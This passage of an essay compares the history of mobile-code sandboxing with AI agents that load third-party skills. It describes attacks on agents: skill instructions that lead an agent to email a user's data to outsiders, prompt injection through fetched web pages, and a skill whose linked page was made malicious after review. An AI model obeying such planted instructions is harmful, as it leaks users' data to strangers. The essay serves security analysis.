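# What the failures of mobile-code sandboxing predict for AI agents that load untrusted skills

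## Applets, ActiveX controls and agent skills: how each reaches a machine and what it may do there

Mobile code is a program that a user's computer fetches from another party's machine and runs, often without anyone deliberately installing it. It became common from 1995, when web browsers began to run small programs that came with web pages. AI agents are language models connected to tools that let them read files, run commands and send messages for a user. They now load "skills" from strangers in much the same way. A skill is a folder containing a plain-language instruction file, and often scripts, that an agent loads to perform a particular kind of task.

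Sun Microsystems and Microsoft, the first companies to let browsers run other people's programs, started from different assumptions. A Java applet was a small program in a web page, written in Sun's Java language and run by a browser plug-in. Sun assumed that the author might be hostile. An applet could draw in its own rectangle of the page and connect to the server it came from, but the Java runtime's Security Manager denied it access to the user's files. Microsoft's ActiveX controls, which followed in 1996, were ordinary compiled Windows code. Internet Explorer used a scheme called Authenticode to show the user who had signed a control, then asked whether to run it. If the user agreed, the control could do anything the user could do.

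JavaScript shares little with Java except the name. It travels as text inside a web page, the browser runs it, and it began with no command for reading the user's disk. Office macros were small programs inside Word and Excel documents. They arrived by email with the documents and ran with the permissions of whoever opened the file. In 1999 the macro virus Melissa used those permissions to make Outlook email an infected document to the first fifty entries in the victim's address book. People opened the messages because they came from the victim's real account.

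Applets, ActiveX controls and agent skills all put a stranger's code on the user's machine, where the operating system did little to protect the user. Windows and Unix decide what a program may do mainly by whose account it runs under. Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for the permissions a program gets solely from that account. If someone starts a game and a tax program, both can read that person's letters, no matter who wrote the game. Protection against a stranger's program therefore had to come from the browser or the user's own judgement.

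### What a skill folder holds and how an agent loads it

Engineers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, and compared writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Two months later Anthropic published it as an open standard. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The header may also include a licence, notes on compatibility, free-form metadata, and a list of pre-approved tools called "allowed-tools", which is marked "experimental". The body follows in ordinary prose and has no format rules. A skill may also include folders of scripts, reference documents, templates and data. The project's validation tool checks the header and the naming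 rules but not the instructions.

The developer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified", and both descriptions are fair. Much of its appeal is that anyone who can write a memo can write a skill.

An agent loads a skill in stages. At start-up, the harness (the software around the model) copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's first message. This uses about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. The model compares each user request with the descriptions and, if one seems to fit, opens that skill's SKILL.md. The whole body of the file then enters the model's context, the text it is working from. The instructions may point to further files, which the model opens only if the task calls for them.

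According to the Agent Skills guide for agent developers, most products let the model choose which skill to use instead of matching keywords in the harness. The model bases this choice on text that the skill's author writes.

Unlike the other files, a script runs when the model issues a command, and only its output comes back to the model. One of Anthropic's first skills included a script that extracts the form fields from a PDF, and the model could run it without loading either the script or the PDF into its context. This uses little context, and unlike a model, code gives the same result each time. But the model can also run a program it has never read. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the format's structural weaknesses, because a script can do anything its environment permits while returning a harmless-looking line of output to the model.

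*SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which an agent can call it. The survey distinguishes skills from tools, which are single operations with a fixed interface, such as a web search, and from plans, which an agent draws up once and discards. A skill persists and can direct many tools in sequence. In a benchmark the survey cites, skills curated by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered it slightly. Users therefore have a good reason to want other people's skills, as they once had for wanting applets.

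### How skills reach a machine, and how many have

The simplest way to get an agent skill is from a public marketplace. On Vercel's registry skills.sh, *The Agent Skills Directory*, a user installs a skill by running a single command that names a code repository. Companies also share skills internally, and users of Anthropic's chat application can upload them as zip files.

Another route is much more like the applet's. Many agents search the project they are working on for skill folders, so a user who downloads a repository for some other purpose may also get a skill without installing it. The Agent Skills guide advises makers of agents to "consider" loading such skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted, but a product can follow the standard without doing this.

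By late 2026 the format was close to universal among agents. On 22 October, Anthropic handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's announcement, *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), reports that more than 70 agent platforms load skills, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code, and that there are 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones's *Agent Skills*, the foundation's own announcement, attributes these last two figures to skills.sh alone, over seven months. They exclude skills in companies' private libraries, and one developer can install dozens of skills. Security guidance for people who write and install skills was then an item on the proposed roadmap.

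### Whose permissions a skill uses

A skill has no permissions of its own. The format works across agents, but tools and permissions remain specific to the host, as Griffiths (2026) notes in *Build once, run on any agent*. They differ widely even within one company's products. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation, a skill used through the company's API runs in a sealed container with no network access. In the chat application, network access depends on settings. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer, which is the kind of ambient authority some mobile code had thirty years ago.

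Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that the "allowed-tools" field in Claude Code lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user, for the turn in which the skill starts. Every other tool stays available under the user's normal permission settings, so the field does not limit what the skill may touch, as a phone app's permissions would. It takes effect for a skill in a downloaded project even when Claude Code runs unattended in a folder that the user has never trusted. Anthropic tells users to review the field first because "a skill can grant itself broad tool access". Claude Code has a separate field that removes tools while the skill is active, but the skill's author sets it, and a malicious author can leave it out. Outside Claude Code, "allowed-tools" may have no effect; Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's own kit for building agents ignores it.

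Li and colleagues describe the resulting gap in set notation. Let *A* be all the actions open to the agent, including file operations, network calls and starting other programs, and let *D* be the actions a skill declares in its description and header. The user who installs the skill looks at *D*, but nothing in the specification confines the skill to *D*, so it can also do everything else in *A*, in every later session. This slightly overstates the skill's freedom, at least in Claude Code, where a cautious user still gets a prompt before an unlisted tool runs. But that prompt depends on the user's settings, not the skill's declaration, and the more the user has relaxed those settings to get work done, the closer the skill's access comes to all of *A*.

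The earlier ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023, did better on this point. They ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations in a typed manifest, and had to pass a review before publication. Few people built or used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Li and colleagues attribute the low uptake partly to these restrictions, because writing a plugin took programming expertise and a plugin could not express a long procedure.

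In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated the principle of least privilege, under which each component should get only the permissions that its task needs. Skills don't follow this principle by default, and Anthropic's advice to users relies on trust instead. The October 2025 announcement recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing the rest thoroughly, with special attention to code dependencies and to any instruction to contact outside servers. The documentation is stricter. It recommends using only skills that users wrote themselves or obtained from Anthropic, and compares adding a skill to installing software. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a registry of a million skills by other people.

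### The script and the sentence

Suppose a user installs a skill for expense reports. Its description reads "totals receipts and prepares the monthly expense report". The folder contains a script that adds up the receipts and a SKILL.md file that ends with an instruction to email the finished report to an address outside the user's company. At the end of March, the user asks for the month's expenses. The model matches the request to the description, opens SKILL.md, runs the script to get the total, writes the report and emails it to the outside address.

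The agent has done its job if the address belongs to the user's accountant, but it has stolen data (exfiltration) if the address belongs to a stranger. The instruction can be identical in both cases, including the address. A small firm might publish the skill it uses to send accounts to its own accountant, and everyone else who installs an identical copy would send their accounts to someone they have never met. Whether the instruction is legitimate depends on the user's relationship with the recipient, which the skill's folder doesn't record.

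A skill can therefore do harm through its script or through a sentence in its instructions. The script is mobile code in the old sense. A dishonest version could open a network connection and send out the receipts itself. The defences that browser makers built are at least aimed at that kind of act. A reviewer can look for the connection, and a container without network access will block it. The sentence contains no code, but it can lead the agent to send the receipts with a mail tool that the user connected on purpose, and isolating the script does not prevent this. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a malicious skill can direct the model to misuse its tools as well as to execute code. Attackers have already planted malicious skills in a major public marketplace.

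Applets had only the first channel. Macros came closer to the second, since the Melissa macro virus also used the victim's own mail program to send messages, but its instructions were still program code.

### A deputy with two masters

The sentence that misuses the agent's mailbox has a well-known precedent. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a mishap from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to that directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had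 permission for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy argues that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the company, and could not express which one it meant to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its own permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. Hardy insists that the code for debugging output was correct when written and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because other files were also sensitive and some requests to write in that directory might be legitimate. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable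 tokens that both name a resource and grant the right to use it. Users would give the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file could not direct output there. UT Austin's lecture slides on the case, *Confused Deputy*, blame "too much ambient authority".

In the expense example, the agent is the deputy. It has access to the user's mailbox and files, and it takes directions from both the user and the skill's author. When it sends the report, the mail server checks whether the account may send mail, which it may. The agent is worse off than the compiler in one respect. The compiler received the file name separately from its own code, whereas a model receives the user's request, the skill's instructions and the text of the receipts as one run of language. Li and colleagues contrast this with databases, where programmers learned to send a query and its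 values through separate channels so that the database never runs a value as a command.

Engineers call the general problem prompt injection. A model reads text from an outsider while working and obeys it as if its user had written it. In the textbook case, a web page or an email contains instructions addressed to the agent, which the agent should treat as information and not follow. That rule doesn't work for skills, because the user installs a skill so that the agent will follow it. An agent that ignored instructions in files would ignore every skill, including trustworthy ones. A trustworthy skill can also expose the agent to the textbook case. If the skill sends the agent to an outside web page, whoever controls that page can add their own instructions, and Anthropic warns that a trustworthy skill can become unsafe in this way when its sources change.

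Each mechanism meant to protect users from harmful applets, ActiveX controls, JavaScript and macros yields a prediction about skills. Two questions apply to each prediction, and their answers can differ. The first is whether the old mechanism failed for a reason that also applies to a folder of instructions and scripts. We can predict a good deal about skills from a mechanism that failed because users approve whatever stands between them and their work, but nothing from a programming error peculiar to one version of Java. The second is whether the evidence agrees with the prediction. There is little evidence so far, since the skill format is only fourteen months old in December 2026.

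## Verifying code before it runs, and why plain-language instructions have no equivalent

Sun's first defence against hostile applets was to check their code before it ran. A Java compiler turns a programmer's source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the Java runtime on the user's machine carries out. The browser received only the bytecode, so it could not tell whether an honest compiler had produced it or someone had altered it to break the rules of the language. The runtime therefore passed all incoming bytecode through a verifier, which tried to prove that the code followed those rules and blocked it if the proof failed. Proving a property of a program by examining it before it runs is called static verification.

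### What Java's verifier proved

Java instructions take their inputs from a stack, a pile of values in memory, and leave their results on top of it. According to *HotJava(tm)*, an undated security guide to the browser that Sun wrote in Java, the verifier first checked the file's format, then read through the instructions without running them. At each point it worked out the type, such as integer or object reference, of every value on the stack and in the program's local variables. The guide calls this set of types the "type state".

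The guide's example has three instructions. The first loads an integer, so the stack holds one integer. The second loads the number 5, so it holds two. The third adds them and leaves one. If either value had been a reference to an object, the verifier would have rejected the program at the addition, because code that can do arithmetic on references can make up its own memory addresses. The method works only because the type state before a Java instruction always determines the type state after it. PostScript, a language for printers, lacks this property because its "add" operator gives an integer or a real number depending on the values.

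Jumps need another rule because a program can reach the top of a loop either from the code above or from the bottom of the loop. The verifier required both routes to arrive with exactly the same type state, so it could check the loop without calculating how many times it would run. This rule also excluded some harmless programs. A loop that copied a list onto the stack item by item might do no damage, but the verifier rejected it because the stack would be one value higher on each pass.

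These checks also protected Java's access rules. A Java programmer can mark a variable as private so that code in other classes cannot read it. In many older languages, a program can bypass this restriction by treating an object as if it had a different type. The guide's example is a credit card number held by billing software, which an applet should not be able to extract this way.

Sun had later layers of the runtime, rather than the verifier, decide which files an applet could open and which servers it could contact. No layer checked what an applet was for, and a video-conferencing applet and an eavesdropping one could both pass every type check. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) point out in *Java Security* that both need access to the network, the camera and the microphone.

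### The flaws of 1996

Dean and colleagues at Princeton examined HotJava, Netscape Navigator 2.0 and Sun's Java development kit. Some of the flaws they found were in parts of the browser that the verifier was not meant to check. Netscape meant to let an applet connect only to the server it came from, but it identified that server partly from information an attacker could supply, so an applet could reach machines behind a company's firewall. HotJava kept its network settings in public variables, and an applet could change them to send the user's unencrypted browsing through an attacker's machine. Even when the browser correctly limited an applet to its home server, the applet could use that connection to send email to anyone on the internet if the server also ran a mail program.

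Other flaws were in the verifier itself. The Java language had a rule about how new objects must be set up, and several security-critical parts of the runtime relied on that rule to keep applets out, but the verifier accepted bytecode that broke it. An applet could use this to control how the runtime matched names to types, and then read and change variables that should have been out of its reach.

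The Princeton group traced this to Java's lack of a formal semantics, meaning a mathematical definition of what each program does, and of a formal description of its type system. Nobody could prove the verifier correct because nothing specified exactly what it should accept. The browsers had no formal security policy either. According to Java's documentation, load-time checks could determine whether bytecode was safe, but Dean and colleagues showed that some array operations still needed a check while the program ran. *Java Security* (1997), a follow-up report from Princeton, also covered Microsoft's Internet Explorer and again found a significant number of flaws with the same kinds of causes. *Twenty years of Escaping the Java Sandbox*, by Eauvidoum and disk noise, reports that flaws that bypassed the sandbox completely went on to affect every major version of Java.

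Unlike Netscape's mistake about server addresses, the missing definition is relevant to skills, because a verifier can only be as good as the statement of what it is supposed to prove. Researchers were able to supply that definition for code.

### Proving less

One solution was to prove much less about the code. Two years before Java's release, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, wanted to run an untrusted module inside a larger program without letting it damage the rest. Giving the module its own process would have protected the program, but switching between processes was too slow for modules that call each other constantly. Instead, they gave the module its own region of the program's memory and rewrote its machine code so that it could not write or jump outside that region. This protection did not depend on the module's types, private variables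 or original programming language.

Suppose the module's region runs from address 3,000,000 to address 3,999,999. Before every write, the rewritten code takes the address that the module wants to write to, keeps the last six digits and puts a 3 in front. An address already in the region, such as 3,451,207, stays the same. An address outside it, such as 8,451,207, becomes 3,451,207, so the module can only damage its own data. For any address *x*, the write goes to 3,000,000 + (*x* mod 1,000,000), which always lies inside the region. (Real systems do this in binary, where it takes about two quick instructions.)

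A validator can confirm that a module obeys this rule without determining what the module computes. It checks that every write uses an address held in one reserved register (a storage slot in the processor), and that only the digit-replacing step changes that register. It checks jumps in a similar way. These checks require only the code, and their result holds for every input the module receives.

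*Omniware*, by Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe, applied the technique to mobile code on the web. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) instead gave the hard work to the program's author. The user's machine sets a safety policy, and the author sends the program with a formal proof that it meets the policy. The machine only has to check the proof, which is far easier than finding one. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program still meets the policy. The user doesn't need to trust the author, but the proof shows only that the program meets the policy.

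Ordinary PC processors made confinement harder because their instructions vary in length. A program that jumps into the middle of an instruction can make the processor read the remaining bytes as a different instruction that the validator did not check. In *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006), McCamant and Morrisett dealt with this by arranging the code in fixed-size blocks and allowing computed jumps only to the start of a block. They also gave a machine-checked proof that the method was safe. Google's *Native Client*, first published in 2009, used a similar rule to run ordinary compiled programs inside the browser.

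WebAssembly, which the major browser makers designed together, replaced Native Client and is still in use. Like Java bytecode, it uses a stack of typed values. But *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017) presented a formal semantics along with the design, so others could state exactly what validation guarantees and prove it. Jumps can go only to the boundaries of enclosing blocks, which lets a validator check a module in a single pass. The runtime confines each module's memory accesses to its own memory, and a module can call only the outside functions the browser gives it.

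These designs removed the obstacle that the Princeton group had found in Java, but none of them assessed a program's purpose. In the years after WebAssembly's release, some websites used valid modules to mine cryptocurrency on their visitors' computers without permission.

### What could anyone prove about a SKILL.md file?

A skill's script is code, so these methods could in principle apply to it, for example if its author compiled it to WebAssembly. They don't work on the instructions in SKILL.md, because verification needs a rule that fixes what each step does. Java's addition instruction always takes two integers and leaves one, regardless of who runs it or why. No such rule exists for "email the finished report to the address below". The model may send the report, ask the user first, or skip the step because the user only wanted a total. What it does depends on which model it is, the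 wording of the request, the other skills it has loaded and the text of the receipts. The same model may also act differently in identical circumstances, because most products generate its words partly at random.

A model is a program whose weights (the numbers set in training) fix the probability of each possible next word for any given text. One could call that a formal semantics, but the only general way to use it is to run the model on one text at a time, and the result for one text guarantees nothing about the next. Java's verifier avoided this problem by reducing countless possible runs to a small number of type states. A verifier for prose would need a similar summary of everything in the model's context, one that let it predict what the model will do.

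Li and colleagues found no equivalent for plain-language skills, and they list the analysis of natural-language instructions first among the open problems in skill security. They report no formal framework for specifying what a skill should do, no tool that can reliably work out what a skill will make an agent do across all possible requests, and no method for showing that a skill's behaviour matches its description. A person reading the file has the same difficulty, because they can see what the skill contains but can't predict every behaviour it will produce.

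They also identify a second gap, which would remain even if models were perfectly predictable. A proof needs a statement to prove, and the only statement of a skill's purpose is its description. The expense skill's description, "totals receipts and prepares the monthly expense report", leaves unclear whether preparing the report includes sending it. Even a better theorem prover therefore couldn't prove that the skill's instructions stay within that description. Li and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, no incremental fix will let a tool separate a planted instruction from an intended one.

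They draw the contrast with code a little too sharply. No program can decide every interesting question about every other program, so code verifiers reject whatever they can't prove safe, as Java's did with the harmless loop. A verifier for prose could be equally cautious, but it would have to assume that any sentence might lead the agent to do anything the agent is able to do. It would then have to reject every skill, or accept every skill on the understanding that each may use all of the agent's permissions, and in either case the user would learn nothing about a particular skill.

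The expense skill can also be harmless for the firm that wrote it but harmful for a stranger who installs an identical copy. A checker that examines only the folder must give both copies the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them, however cautious it is.

Sometimes the harmful text is outside the skill's folder. Li and colleagues describe an experiment from June 2026 in which researchers at Air Security published a skill whose files contained nothing malicious. The instructions sent the agent to an outside documentation page that the researchers controlled, and they added the payload to that page only after the skill had passed review. They gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Java applets could also fetch more code while running, but the runtime ran the verifier on each new piece when it arrived. There is no comparable test for an agent to run on the instructions it fetches.

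### If verification never covered intent, how much is lost?

The argument about the two copies also applies to instructions written as code. A script that sends the report to a fixed address raises the same difficulty, and no code verifier would resolve it. Java's verifier would pass both the eavesdropping applet and the conferencing one, because verification established that code was confined, not that its intent was good. A defender of the skill format can reply that confinement is still available.

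The text of a SKILL.md file has an effect only when the model calls a tool, and the harness, which is ordinary software, can check each call. For example, it could refuse to send mail to any address outside the user's contacts without interpreting the skill's text. Software fault isolation worked similarly. A step that replaced digits in the memory address ran at every write, and the validator only confirmed that the module could not avoid that step. A skill can't avoid the harness's checks on mail either, as long as the agent can reach the mailbox only through the harness.

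The comparison is weaker for choosing the limits. One memory rule suited every module, because no legitimate module needed to write into another's memory. No single rule suits every skill, because the expense skill needs the user's receipts and perhaps the user's mailbox, while a skill that renames photographs needs neither. Someone has to set limits for each skill, and the format doesn't require the author to state what the skill needs. Li and colleagues conclude that even when a product confines a skill, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether the confinement is adequate.

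Skills also lack the separation that Java maintained between programs. Java's verifier helped keep an applet from reading a credit card number held by billing software running beside it. A model's context has no private variables, and when the model calls the mail tool, there is no reliable record of which part of the context led to the call. To stop the expense skill from sending outside mail, a harness may therefore have to block all outside mail from the agent while the skill is in its context, even mail the user asks it to send.

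Confinement protects users less from an agent's skills than it did from applets. An applet that drew a chart could do its whole job inside a corner of the page, where it had little to steal. Conferencing applets were an exception, because the access they needed for their job was enough to do harm. Most useful skills are in the same position, because people use agents to read their files and send their mail.

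The reply is therefore right that skills have lost no guarantee about intent, since code never had one. But a browser could automatically confine an unfamiliar applet, using a rule its author didn't set, and keep it apart from everything else on the machine. Users of skills have lost most of that protection for the plain-language instructions, though they could still have it for the scripts.

### A soundness theorem for skills

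*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tests how far formal proof can go. It presents SkillFortify, a tool that checks whether a skill uses more access than it declares. The tool covers eight resources: files, the network, environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), the command shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. Each resource has four levels of access, ordered none < read < write < admin.

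The tool scans the skill for features that suggest a need for access. A web address implies at least read access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. For each resource *r*, the tool compares this inferred level *I*(*r*) with the level *D*(*r*) that the skill declares, and reports a violation if *I*(*r*) is higher. Bhardwaj proves that if the tool reports no violations, no run of the skill will use any resource above its declared level. If a run uses resource *r* at level *l*, then *l* ≤ *I*(*r*), because the inference never underestimates the level used, and *I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*), because the tool found no violation. So *l* ≤ *D*(*r*).

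The second step is only a comparison, so everything depends on the first. Bhardwaj is careful to say that it holds only for the operations that the tool extracts from the skill:

| Part or behaviour of the skill | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|
| Commands, web addresses and environment variables that the tool extracts from code and configuration | Yes |
| The skill's metadata, including declared access | Yes |
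| A command that a script assembles from fragments while running | No |
| A web address that a script reads from a file | No |
| Content that the skill fetches later | No |
| How a model interprets the written instructions | No |
| A name chosen to resemble a trusted skill's name | No |

The tool searches the instructions for recognisable items such as commands and addresses, but it doesn't model what an agent will do after reading them. The paper states that its guarantee does not cover a harmless-looking skill whose wording leads the model into unintended actions. The expense skill's instruction to send the report away needs no web address, shell command or environment variable, because the agent already has a mail tool. The eight resources do not include a mailbox. Even if the tool counted mail as network access, a thief could declare that access just as an honest author would.

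Even for code, the first step is weaker than the word "theorem" suggests. SkillFortify treats any shell command as write access to the shell. A command can also affect files and the network, but the tool registers that access only if it separately recognises a sign of it. Bhardwaj compares the method with Astrée, an analyser that engineers used to prove the absence of certain errors in Airbus flight software, but does not claim the same status for SkillFortify, because its catalogue of behaviours is necessarily incomplete.

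Bhardwaj also tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills and tool configurations. Half were malicious, covering thirteen types of attack. SkillFortify flagged 250 of the 270 malicious ones, including 21 of the 24 that contained prompt injection, and none of the harmless ones. Of the 20 it missed, 12 relied on deceptive or clashing names, which nobody can recognise without a list of genuine names.

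These figures do not test the theorem, because simple pattern matching accounted for all 250 detections. An additional analysis of how data flows through a skill raised 44 findings, all on skills that pattern matching had already flagged, and Bhardwaj reports this as a negative result. Bhardwaj credits the absence of false alarms to the theorem in one passage but correctly withdraws the claim in a later one, since a method that deliberately overestimates should, if anything, raise more false alarms. The harmless skills came from a generator that gave them no suspicious features, whereas real skills often run programs and use the network for good reasons.

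The benchmark also labels each skill as malicious or harmless regardless of who uses it. The expense skill could not be labelled this way, because the same folder is harmless for one user and harmful for another. So the 21 detections of prompt injection show that the tool recognises some suspicious wording, but not how it would handle an ordinary sentence that harms only some users.

One of the paper's results could apply to plain-language instructions. Bhardwaj shows that if a sandbox checks every action against the skill's declared access while the skill runs, and the skill has no other source of permissions, then no action can exceed that access. This holds whether a script or a sentence led to the action. But SkillFortify includes no such sandbox, and the paper leaves building one to future work.

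## Permission checks inside the Java runtime

Java's Security Manager is a precedent for the sandbox that Bhardwaj leaves to future work, which would check every action while a skill runs. Whenever a program asked to open a file or a network connection, Java's library first called the Security Manager, which either allowed the operation or stopped it with an error. The verifier kept applets from bypassing the library, where these checks were made. Sun made the checks much finer-grained during the 1990s. Oracle, which later took over Java, permanently disabled them in version 24.

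### From one dividing line to many permissions

Java 1.0 let programs on the user's disk do anything but confined remote code, in the form of applets, to the sandbox. The library then had only eight core packages, according to *JEP 411* (2021), in which OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, proposed retiring the Security Manager. The library was small enough for Sun's programmers to put a check in front of every dangerous operation and still keep track of them all.

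The original sandbox blocked even applets that had a good reason to save a file. Java 1.1 therefore introduced signed applets. If the user trusted the signer, the applet got the same access as a local program, with no option in between. Securing Java's *An Introduction to Java 2 Security* calls this "a black-and-white trust model much like ActiveX", although untrusted applets still had to stay in the sandbox.

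Java 1.1 also let trusted code connect to databases and call programs on other machines, and Sun's engineers no longer wanted all trusted code to have every power. *Going Beyond the Sandbox* (Gong, Mueller and colleagues, 1997) announced a new design for Java 1.2. *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2* (Gong and Schemers, 1998) explained its central concept, the protection domain, which is a group of classes (the units of Java code) that share the same permissions. The runtime assigned each class to a domain as it loaded the class, based on where the code came from and who had signed it. A policy listed what each domain could do. For example, it might let one program read a single folder and another contact a single server.

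Under the new design, even code on the user's own disk counted as untrusted until the policy granted it permissions, so a local program could have less access than an applet. Sun was applying least privilege to separate pieces of code inside one running program.

### Stack inspection, step by step

Separate permissions are hard to apply because pieces of code call each other. Suppose an applet with almost no permissions calls a library that has every permission, and the library opens a file. If the runtime checked only the library's permissions, any applet could borrow them, much as the user in Hardy's story borrowed the compiler's right to write to the billing directory.

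Java's solution was to count the permissions of everyone involved. A running program keeps a call stack, a list of the pieces of code that are waiting for one another to finish, with the most recent at the top. (It is separate from the stack of values that the verifier examined.) Holzinger, Triller and colleagues describe the check in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016). In outline it runs as follows:

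1. Library code that is about to do something sensitive asks for a named permission, such as reading a certain file.
2. The runtime takes the most recent caller on the stack and looks up its protection domain.
3. If the domain lacks the permission, the runtime raises an error and the operation does not happen.
4. If the domain has the permission and this caller used a command called doPrivileged, the runtime stops looking and allows the operation.
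5. Otherwise the runtime moves to the next caller and repeats the test. If it gets to the end of the stack without finding anyone who lacks the permission, it allows the operation.

Let the callers be numbered from 1, the most recent, to *n*, and let *P*(*i*) be the set of permissions held by caller *i*. Let *k* be the number of the most recent caller that used doPrivileged, or *n* if none did. The runtime allows an operation that needs permission *p* only if *p* belongs to *P*(1) ∩ *P*(2) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*k*). An applet gains no permissions by calling a more powerful library, unless the library uses doPrivileged, because the applet's own small set of permissions is part of the intersection.

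Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, the later proposal to disable the Security Manager, give an example that shows why doPrivileged was necessary. A program with no permission to read files asks Java for the current date and time. To answer, Java's date code has to read a time-zone file that comes with the runtime. Leaving out some intermediate steps, the stack looks like this:

| Position | Code on the stack | May it read the time-zone file? | Did it use doPrivileged? |
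|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most recent) | Java's file-reading code | Yes | No |
| 2 | Java's date code | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The program | No | No |

The runtime checks the file-reading code, then the date code, and stops there because the date code used doPrivileged, so the program gets the time. Without doPrivileged, the runtime would have gone on to check the program, found that it had no permission, and refused access to the time-zone file. The runtime also refuses if the program tries to open the file itself, because the date code isn't on the stack.

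A library developer who uses doPrivileged is vouching that the operation is safe no matter who requests it. That is true of the date code because the caller can't choose which file it reads. If the caller could choose the file, the date code would be as easy to misuse as Tymshare's compiler.

Critics complained that stack inspection depended on incidental details of how Sun had built Java. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, answered them by modelling it in an established logic for access control, in which each decision corresponds to constructing a proof. The mechanism therefore had a sounder theoretical footing than Java's first verifier, but it was still hard to reason about. Fournet and Gordon, in *Stack Inspection*, formalized its semantics and found them "complex and subtle".

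### Why hardly anyone wrote a policy

Browsers supplied a ready-made policy for applets. For other Java programs, the Security Manager was off by default, and a developer who turned it on had to write a policy first.

OpenJDK illustrates the difficulty with the example of a developer who only wants to stop a program from reading files outside one folder. With the Security Manager on, the developer had to grant permission to read that folder and also to perform every other sensitive operation the program needed, such as writing files. Each had to be listed because the policy language had no way to express "everything except reading files".

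Stack inspection lengthened the lists of permissions that programs needed. If a library opens a network connection without using doPrivileged, every program that calls the library needs network permission too, even if it opens no connections itself. A careful library author could prevent this, but few developers wanted to learn the rules for doing it safely. It was easier to grant AllPermission, which allows everything and so defeated the purpose of the checks. Mullan and Buckley report that, in their experience, most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager granted AllPermission. The checks also slowed programs down, which was why Java's developers had left the Security Manager off by default.

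The Java library had grown beyond the eight packages of Java 1.0. According to Mullan and Buckley, more than 1,000 of its methods had to check for permission, and more than 1,200 had to use their own stronger permissions on behalf of a caller, as the date code did. The maintainers had to review every change to these methods with the Security Manager in mind. Some permissions also let a program carry out a series of individually safe steps whose overall effect should have required a stronger permission.

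Ron Pressler gave a more general explanation in *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (2021), an essay on Inside Java, the Oracle Java team's site. Pressler sorts sandboxes by where they check permissions. A shallow sandbox limits which commands the confined code may call. A deep sandbox lets the code call any command and checks permissions further down, close to the point where something writes to a file or contacts a server.

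Stack inspection is a path-dependent form of deep sandboxing, so whether it allows an operation can depend on how the program reached it. Suppose two commands, *foo* and *bar*, both end up writing to the same configuration file. A shallow sandbox might forbid *foo*. A simple deep sandbox would allow or block the write regardless of how the program reached it. A path-dependent deep sandbox could block the write when it comes through *foo* and allow it through *bar*, perhaps because *bar* is known to write the file safely.

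Pressler prefers a deep sandbox for a program that uses many complicated commands, because it requires analysing only a small number of final operations instead of perhaps hundreds of thousands of possible calls. But path dependence ties the policy to the internal workings of the program and every library it uses, so an update to any of them can change which permissions the policy must grant. Pressler concludes that the Security Manager's flexibility made it ineffective, because people either used it wrongly or were put off using it at all. The essay recommends simple deep sandboxes instead, such as the containers and virtual machines that operating systems provide.

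These accounts come from people who had to maintain the Security Manager and wanted to stop, and they cite their own experience rather than a survey. But the reaction to JEP 411 is consistent with their accounts. Java 17 began to print warnings whenever a program enabled the Security Manager, and Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of the warnings. Several of the few projects that supported the Security Manager, including the web server Tomcat, then dropped their support.

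There is also independent evidence that developers misused the Security Manager. *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (Coker, Maass and colleagues, 2015) examined how 36 open-source applications used it and found that developers did not need all its flexibility. They regularly misunderstood or misused the mechanism, and some of their policies allowed sandboxed code to switch the sandbox off. The paper then derived two restrictions, one on changing the Security Manager and one on gaining extra privileges. Enforcing these while programs ran stopped a representative share of Java 7 exploits without breaking the harmless applications. Some of Java's flexibility had therefore been more useful to attackers than to anyone else. The sample is small and excludes developers who considered using the Security Manager but gave up.

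### How hostile code escaped

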